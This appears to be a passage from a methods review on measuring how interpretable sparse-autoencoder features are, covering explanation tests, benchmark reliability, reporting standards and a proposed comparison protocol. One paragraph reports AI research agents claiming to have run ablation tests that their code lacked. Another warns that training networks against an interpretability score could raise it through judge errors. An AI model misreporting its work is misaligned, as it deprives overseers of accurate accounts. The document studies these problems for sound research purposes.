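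Explanations written from activating text did better on the input test, and output-based explanations did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Explanations that combined all the evidence generally did best on both tests. For Gemma 2, they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points.

Each method scored higher on the test that most resembles its own evidence, so the results don't show that either is better overall. They do show that a good explanation of what activates a feature can be a poor guide to what the feature does. The input test is lenient. The faulty explanation "the word 'late'" would pass if only one of the five sentences used the word to mean "dead", as long as none of the other five activated the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy, and the best results for features in the main stream of activations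 between layers were around 66 per cent. After allowing for lucky guesses, this means the judge recognised the right text only about half the time.

Output-based explanations can also describe features with no activating examples. In some Gemma 2 dictionaries, up to 29 per cent of features never activated on the available text. The researchers built prompts for 1,850 such features, using the output-based explanations and the tokens those explanations were based on. The prompts activated 576 of the features. In 423 cases, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough. Such prompts show that a feature can activate, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

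### Linking what activates a feature to what it does

Liu and colleagues built an agent called DAFI that writes separate explanations of a feature's inputs and its effect, plus a third of how the two are connected. It tests all three and revises them for up to ten rounds. For 215 of 250 features from Gemma 2 2B, the explanations of both the inputs and the effect passed. The researchers then compared the two meanings:

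| Relation | Share of features | Example: activated by | Example: promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but connected | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The shares depend on how strictly one defines "the same meaning", since tourism and tourist destinations could count as one topic. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared explanations of 100 features by hand and judged 41 pairs similar and 13 unrelated. Both studies still found that the two explanations differ for most features but are usually related in a sensible way.

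On 100 features, DAFI's explanations of effects scored 66.7 per cent, compared with 27.8 per cent for the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues that records changes in token scores. An explanation scores higher for covering tokens that the feature promotes and lower for covering tokens that it suppresses. DAFI revises its explanations using this same measure, while the other method makes only one attempt. The comparison therefore shows that feedback helps, but a fair test of the final explanations would use a measure that DAFI had not used to revise them.

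### Does a better score predict usefulness?

Liu and colleagues also tested DAFI on a practical task, steering, in which someone amplifies a feature to push a model's output towards a concept. They took 500 pairs of concepts and features from a benchmark called AxBench and had a language model use DAFI's explanations and scores to decide which features to keep. Across different numbers of features kept, steering with the selected features worked 23 per cent better than steering with all of them. It also beat an existing filter, based on each feature's output score, by 30.5 per cent, which implies that the existing filter did about 6 per cent worse than no filter. A score based on a feature's output can therefore be a poor guide to steering. We can't tell how much of DAFI's gain came from its explanations and how much from its scores.

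For whole dictionaries, the main evidence comes from *SAEBench*, in which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs. They tested them with eight measures, including an automated interpretability score similar to detection. Several other measures are closer to practical tasks. RAVEL, for example, tests whether changing a few features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak.

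Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. The Matryoshka design did slightly worse than others on these traditional measures but substantially better at separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated interpretability scores often don't distinguish clearly between designs, and a score that is nearly the same for every design can't predict which one will do better on a task.

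A weak relation between an interpretability score and a task measure can also come from a flaw in the task measure. Chanin (2026) audited six of the SAEBench measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of them remove features linked to a concept and check what a simple classifier can still detect. With 500 features removed, the scores on these two measures fell as the dictionaries trained for longer, as if training made a dictionary worse. A team that compared its interpretability scores with either measure might find a negative correlation and wrongly blame the interpretability scores.

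The automated interpretability score had the opposite weakness. Its average for one dictionary varied by only about 0.004 over five random seeds. But when Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, the score could not reliably distinguish differences between the variants from the noise of retraining. Only seven of 34 measures could: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of a classification test and one part of RAVEL. The rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44 for four very different dictionaries, but only 0.08 for the four similar variants.

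Such low figures don't prove that the underlying properties are unrelated, because random error weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.36, a true correlation of 0.8 between them will appear as 0.24. Before testing whether interpretability predicts usefulness, a team needs a task measure that gives stable results for the dictionaries it wants to compare. In Chanin's audit, the best candidate was a test of how well one or a few features can classify text, averaged over 113 data sets. The older version, which used five data sets, was less reliable.

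The team also needs to compare the dictionary with simpler methods. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such baselines beat sparse autoencoders on several of their tasks. Chanin cites Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) among those who have questioned how sparse autoencoders compare with supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples. If a classifier trained directly on a model's activations does a job better than the dictionary, usefulness for that job is no longer a reason to prefer the dictionary, though it may still help people understand the model.

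### Scoring legibility and usefulness separately

A defender of interpretability scores could reply that they were never meant to predict success on tasks. Legibility, meaning how well a judge can understand a feature, is separate from usefulness. The bird-foot feature can be legible even if the network hardly uses it, and a direction that nobody can describe might work well for steering. Combining legibility and usefulness into a single score would hide both cases, since good steering results could offset the obscurity of a dictionary's features.

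This is a good argument for separate scores, but it doesn't justify reporting legibility alone when a paper presents interpretable features as a way to predict or control a model. In Huang's experiment, using explanation scores to choose which neurons to edit would usually have worked about as well as choosing at random. Barez and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the important failures that behavioural tests miss. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that understanding features makes models safer.

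A team that wants to make both kinds of claim should measure three things on the same features: how well the explanations predict activation, how well they predict the effect of changing that activation, and how much the features help with a named task compared with a method that uses no dictionary. It can then check whether the more legible features are also more useful. A team that has measured only activation should choose labels that describe only what activates the feature. For example, a feature that activates on text about lying may have no influence on whether the model lies, so "text about lying" is a safer label than "deception".

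## Writing the protocol down so that others can repeat it

To repeat a measurement, another team has to rebuild the items, run the same judge and calculate the score in the same way. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the procedure for SAEBench's automated score in unusual detail. A language model receives 15 passages of 21 tokens, with brackets around every token whose activation exceeds 1 per cent of the highest activation found, and writes an explanation. The judge then reads 14 new passages without brackets and lists those it predicts will activate the feature. The score is the share of the 14 that it classifies correctly.

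Someone who follows this recipe still needs the same text, because the threshold for brackets depends on the highest activation in the collection. If the highest activation in a small collection is 50, the threshold is 0.5. If a larger collection contains an activation of 80, the threshold rises to 0.8, and tokens with activations between 0.5 and 0.8 are no longer bracketed.

### The Minimum Reporting Checklist and the Stability Check

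*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a checklist for papers that report automated scores:

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Text source | Name, size and kind of text |
| Sampling | Number of activating passages and how the team chose them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws; a single draw counts as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | The intraclass correlation, the top-k overlap or both |

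The last field comes from the Stability Check described earlier, which repeats the scoring with several random draws and requires an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5 and a top-k overlap of at least twice chance. Van der Ben and colleagues say that passing is a minimum condition and does not guarantee validity. For example, a clue that gives away the answer in every draw adds no variation between draws, so a score based on it could pass easily.

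The checklist covers the choices that the study varied, but it has no field for the judge, the non-activating passages or the prompts, all of which can change a score. For example, the paper's appendix describes simulation as predicting the activation of every token, but under the prompt printed there, the judge gives one number per text. If the study used that prompt, each 32-token passage supplied one prediction instead of 32, which could help explain why the simulation scores changed so much between draws.

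The most useful things to publish are the items, their correct answers, and the judge's reply to each one. With these, other researchers can recalculate the score, look for clues and try a different judge, even if the paper describes the sampling badly. The files are small, since a hundred 32-token passages for each of 1,000 features come to 3.2 million tokens, or roughly 13 megabytes of text. The next most useful details are the exact versions of the judge and the code, and then the number of draws.

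### Publishing the items, the answers and the code

Neuronpedia stored its judges' answers but not which tokens it had marked, so the study of explanation-free rules had to reconstruct the marks. Neuronpedia also hadn't recorded which version of the scoring software it installed, so the main check was whether the reconstruction reproduced the order of the stored items. It did in every run, compared with only 18 per cent of runs when the number of marks was off by one, which is strong evidence that the reconstructed marks are correct. This work would have been unnecessary if Neuronpedia had stored the marks.

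The stored results also disagree with one another. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports three averages for the same 1,001 runs:

- 0.845 from the scores that Neuronpedia displays
- 0.838 from the judges' answers
- 0.821 from a stored field that says whether each answer was correct.

The largest gap, 0.024, is nearly as big as the published difference of 0.03 between two dictionaries. Because Neuronpedia kept the individual answers, the researcher could find the discrepancy and choose which record to trust.

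A list of settings can't replace the code. In delphi, EleutherAI's scoring program, setting "center_examples" to "True" has left the passages uncentred since a change to the code, so a paper that reported the setting accurately would still mislead its readers. Descriptions by AI research agents also need to be checked against the code. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes agents that claimed to have removed parts of a network to test their findings, when their code contained no such test. Tan and colleagues are building a second agent that compares a study's plan with its code and reruns the experiments, but they don't yet know how to evaluate that agent.

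*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a 2023 comparison of nine image networks, is a good model for human studies. It came with more than 130,000 anonymous responses, each with the person's choice, confidence and reaction time, and the images they saw. The researchers released the rejected responses separately from the accepted ones. Some were rejected only because the worker had taken part before, and researchers could use these to test whether practice raises scores. A year later, Zimmermann and colleagues used the accepted responses to calibrate and test their automated score.

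Copyright can limit what a team may publish. Neuronpedia doesn't state a licence for its data, so *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* plans to release a hash of each passage instead of the text. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, which readers can use to check that they have downloaded the right passage. This works only while Neuronpedia keeps the passages online. Using openly licensed text from the start avoids the problem.

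### When a judge is no longer available

Neuronpedia's runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash date from February 2025, and Google shut the model down in June 2026. The replacement judge, Gemma 3 27b, often returned lists that the scoring program could not read. As a result, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* could compare Gemma's scores on only 386 of the 500 features.

Open weights help because a team can keep a copy, but the weights alone don't determine the score. Llama 3.1 70b averaged 0.812 in the stored runs and 0.861 when the researcher ran it locally on the reconstructed items. The 0.049 difference exceeds the published gap between the two dictionaries. The local run used different software, and the judge's replies were randomly sampled. Repeated requests to the commercial judge Jev returned identical values for fewer than 10 per cent of tokens, although the two sets of values correlated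 at 0.995 or higher.

An open model is the better main judge, provided the team stores the model's weights, software version, settings and raw replies. A team that relies on a commercial model should run that model's likely successor on the same items while both are available.

### Preregistration

Before collecting data, researchers who preregister a study write down the hypothesis, the analysis and what each possible result would mean. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* preregistered most of its tests and gave each one a fixed set of verdicts.

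In one test, the researcher checked whether the clue in centred passages changes which of a feature's explanations scores best. Most of the 49 features had two explanations. When the researcher replaced the centred passages with passages cut at random offsets, the best explanation changed for 13 features (27 per cent). The decision rule required the best explanation to change for at least 25 per cent of features, and the change to be significantly larger than the disagreement between two halves of the same set. The result met the first condition. But the halves disagreed about the best explanation for 25 per cent of features in one set and 31 per cent in the other, so random error could explain the change and the verdict was "not shown".

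Without the second condition, the 27 per cent might have looked like evidence of harm. Ten passages per feature were too few to rank the explanations reliably, so the clue could still be harmful despite the verdict. According to the paper, the test neither shows nor excludes a change in the explanations' order.

Another rule distinguished between a small effect and an uncertain one. The researcher compared how well counting marks worked on two dictionaries whose published scores differed by 0.03. The rule allowed three verdicts:

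- "as large as the published gap", if the difference was at least 0.03 and its 95 per cent interval excluded zero
- "equal to within it", if the whole interval lay between −0.03 and 0.03
- "not resolved", in all other cases.

The difference was −0.028, with an interval from −0.041 to −0.015. The interval excluded zero, but the size of the difference could have been smaller or larger than 0.03, so the verdict was "not resolved".

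Researchers who preregister a plan can still change it or explore the data. In one paper's trial run, a simulation method failed on 21 of 100 passages, so the researcher changed a setting before the full run and recorded the change. The researcher also used a dagger to mark analyses chosen after seeing the data. However, the researcher plans to release the preregistrations only when the paper is published, so readers cannot yet check them. A dated copy in a public registry would solve this.

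### When the score becomes a training target

Zimmermann and colleagues would like a version of their score that a training procedure can optimize directly, so that engineers can train networks to be interpretable. But the resulting networks could score well without being easier for people to understand.

Selecting features by their score is safer than training a network to raise that score. Suppose a score is the sum of a feature's true clarity and the judge's error, with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points. If a team picks the highest-scoring features in an existing network, about 80 per cent of those features' lead over the average should be real, because clarity accounts for 100/(100 + 25) of the variance. That ratio no longer holds after training, which can create features unlike any in the original network. If it is easier to raise the score through the judge's errors than by making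 features clearer, training will tend to raise it that way.

Earlier results suggest what might go wrong. An image network could learn features whose top images get high DreamSim similarity scores but don't look similar to people. A dictionary could fill up with features for single words, which scored well even in untrained language models. People would understand those features but learn little about the network. Training an explainer on balanced accuracy would do little to prevent explanations that are too broad, since random non-activating passages rarely expose the problem.

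One safeguard is a held-out judge, a model from another developer whose scores are not used for training, choosing settings or deciding when to stop. If the training judge's average score rises from 0.80 to 0.90 while the held-out judge's rises only from 0.80 to 0.82, most of the gain is probably specific to the training judge. But two judges can share a fault, especially if their developers trained them on similar data.

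The second safeguard is therefore a fresh human test on features from the newly trained network. Answers about the old network's features can't show whether the judge still agrees with people. Barez and colleagues also recommend measuring whether different people interpret an explanation in the same way, for example with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

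If two people each say that half of the passages activate a feature, they will agree on 50 per cent by chance. If they agree on 80 per cent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A low kappa with a high score from the judge suggests that the explanation is clearer to the judge than to people.

### A specimen protocol for comparing two dictionaries

The protocol below is an original synthesis, not a published standard, and it still needs testing as a whole. It compares two ways of training a dictionary, A and B, on the same layer of a language model.

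| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | People who read a feature's explanation can predict which 32-token passages activate it more accurately for B than for A. The smallest difference that matters is 3 percentage points. |
| Dictionaries | Five copies of each design, equal in size and similar in sparsity, trained from different random starting points |
| Features | 100 random features per copy (1,000 in all), each active in at least 300 passages of a named collection of 100 million tokens |
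| Items | Per feature: 50 activating passages from its whole range, 25 random non-activating ones and 25 similar to the activating ones; random offsets and no marks |
| Explanations | One explainer, which sees 40 other activating passages |
| Judges | An open model with stored weights, a second model from another developer, and people who give 12 answers per feature |
| Controls | Shuffled explanations, a fixed list of explanation-free rules, and 50 units with known meanings |
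| Repeats | Three draws of passages, each with a new explanation |
| Analysis | Average balanced accuracy for each copy, then the difference between the two designs with a 95 per cent interval |
| Publication | Dated preregistration, items, all replies including rejected ones, and the exact code |

A separate text-similarity model should choose the 25 similar passages. If the team instead chose them from text that activates neighbouring features, the items would be harder for a dictionary with many closely related features.

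One design counts as better if the difference is at least 3 points and the interval excludes zero. If the whole interval lies between −3 and 3 points, any difference counts as too small to matter. Any other result counts as "not resolved".

The sample is large enough for this rule under plausible assumptions. If feature scores have a standard deviation of 10 points within a copy, and the copies' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points and the interval is about ±1.6 points. The 12,000 human answers would give an interval of about ±1.9 points if people are right 80 per cent of the time. They would cost between $1,200 and $1,900 at the image studies' rate of 10 to 16 cents per usable answer, though reading text may take longer. Scoring every draw with real and shuffled explanations would add roughly $35 for an open judge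 or $330 for a more expensive one, at the prices Paulo and colleagues reported.

Any of these results would void the comparison:

- Shuffled explanations or an explanation-free rule score above 0.55 for either design, which means that judges could answer some items without the right explanation.
- The judge prefers the correct explanation to both a narrower and a broader one for fewer than 45 of the 50 known units.
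- More than 2 per cent of the judge's replies are unreadable.
- The share of features too rare to test differs by more than 10 points between the designs, so the samples represent different parts of the dictionaries.
- The difference measured by the main judge and the difference measured by people are more than 3 points apart.

These limits are judgement calls, and a pilot study could improve them. If only the last condition fails, the human result remains valid, but the judge's result is no longer evidence about people. If the two model judges disagree, the team should report both of their results and rely on the human result.

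### A shared set of features with human scores

A fixed set of features with human answers would let researchers compare scores from older and newer judges. Each new judge would answer the same items using the same explanations. If the old judge averages 0.84 on the set and the new one 0.88, researchers could subtract 0.04 from the new judge's scores before comparing them with older results.

This correction works only if the two judges differ by about the same amount on every kind of feature, which may not be true. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, changing the marks raised Gemma's scores by 0.028 but left Llama's almost unchanged. The set should therefore include features from several networks and kinds of dictionary. If the new judge scores single-word features 0.08 higher and all others the same, a single correction would distort comparisons, and rescoring the old dictionaries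 from their published items would be better.

The 2023 image data already serve this purpose for single neurons, but the score of Zimmermann and colleagues is so close to the noise ceiling that a newer, better judge might not score measurably higher on these data. The text studies described earlier each checked their judges on only 30 to 105 features.

A set of 300 text features with 60 human answers each would need 18,000 answers, which would cost about $1,800 to $2,900 at the same rates. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the noise ceiling would be about 0.89, compared with 0.82 if each feature had 30 answers. Running a new judge on 100 passages per feature would cost less than $20 at the prices above. Staff time would probably cost more than either the human answers or the judge.

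The set would also need new features over time, because developers may train later judges on published answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* raises this possibility for Jev because OpenAI's neuron data have been public since 2023. Replacing 60 features a year would cost about $360 to $580. If the maintainers kept half of the features private, they could check whether a new judge agrees with people much better on the public half, which would suggest that it had seen the answers.
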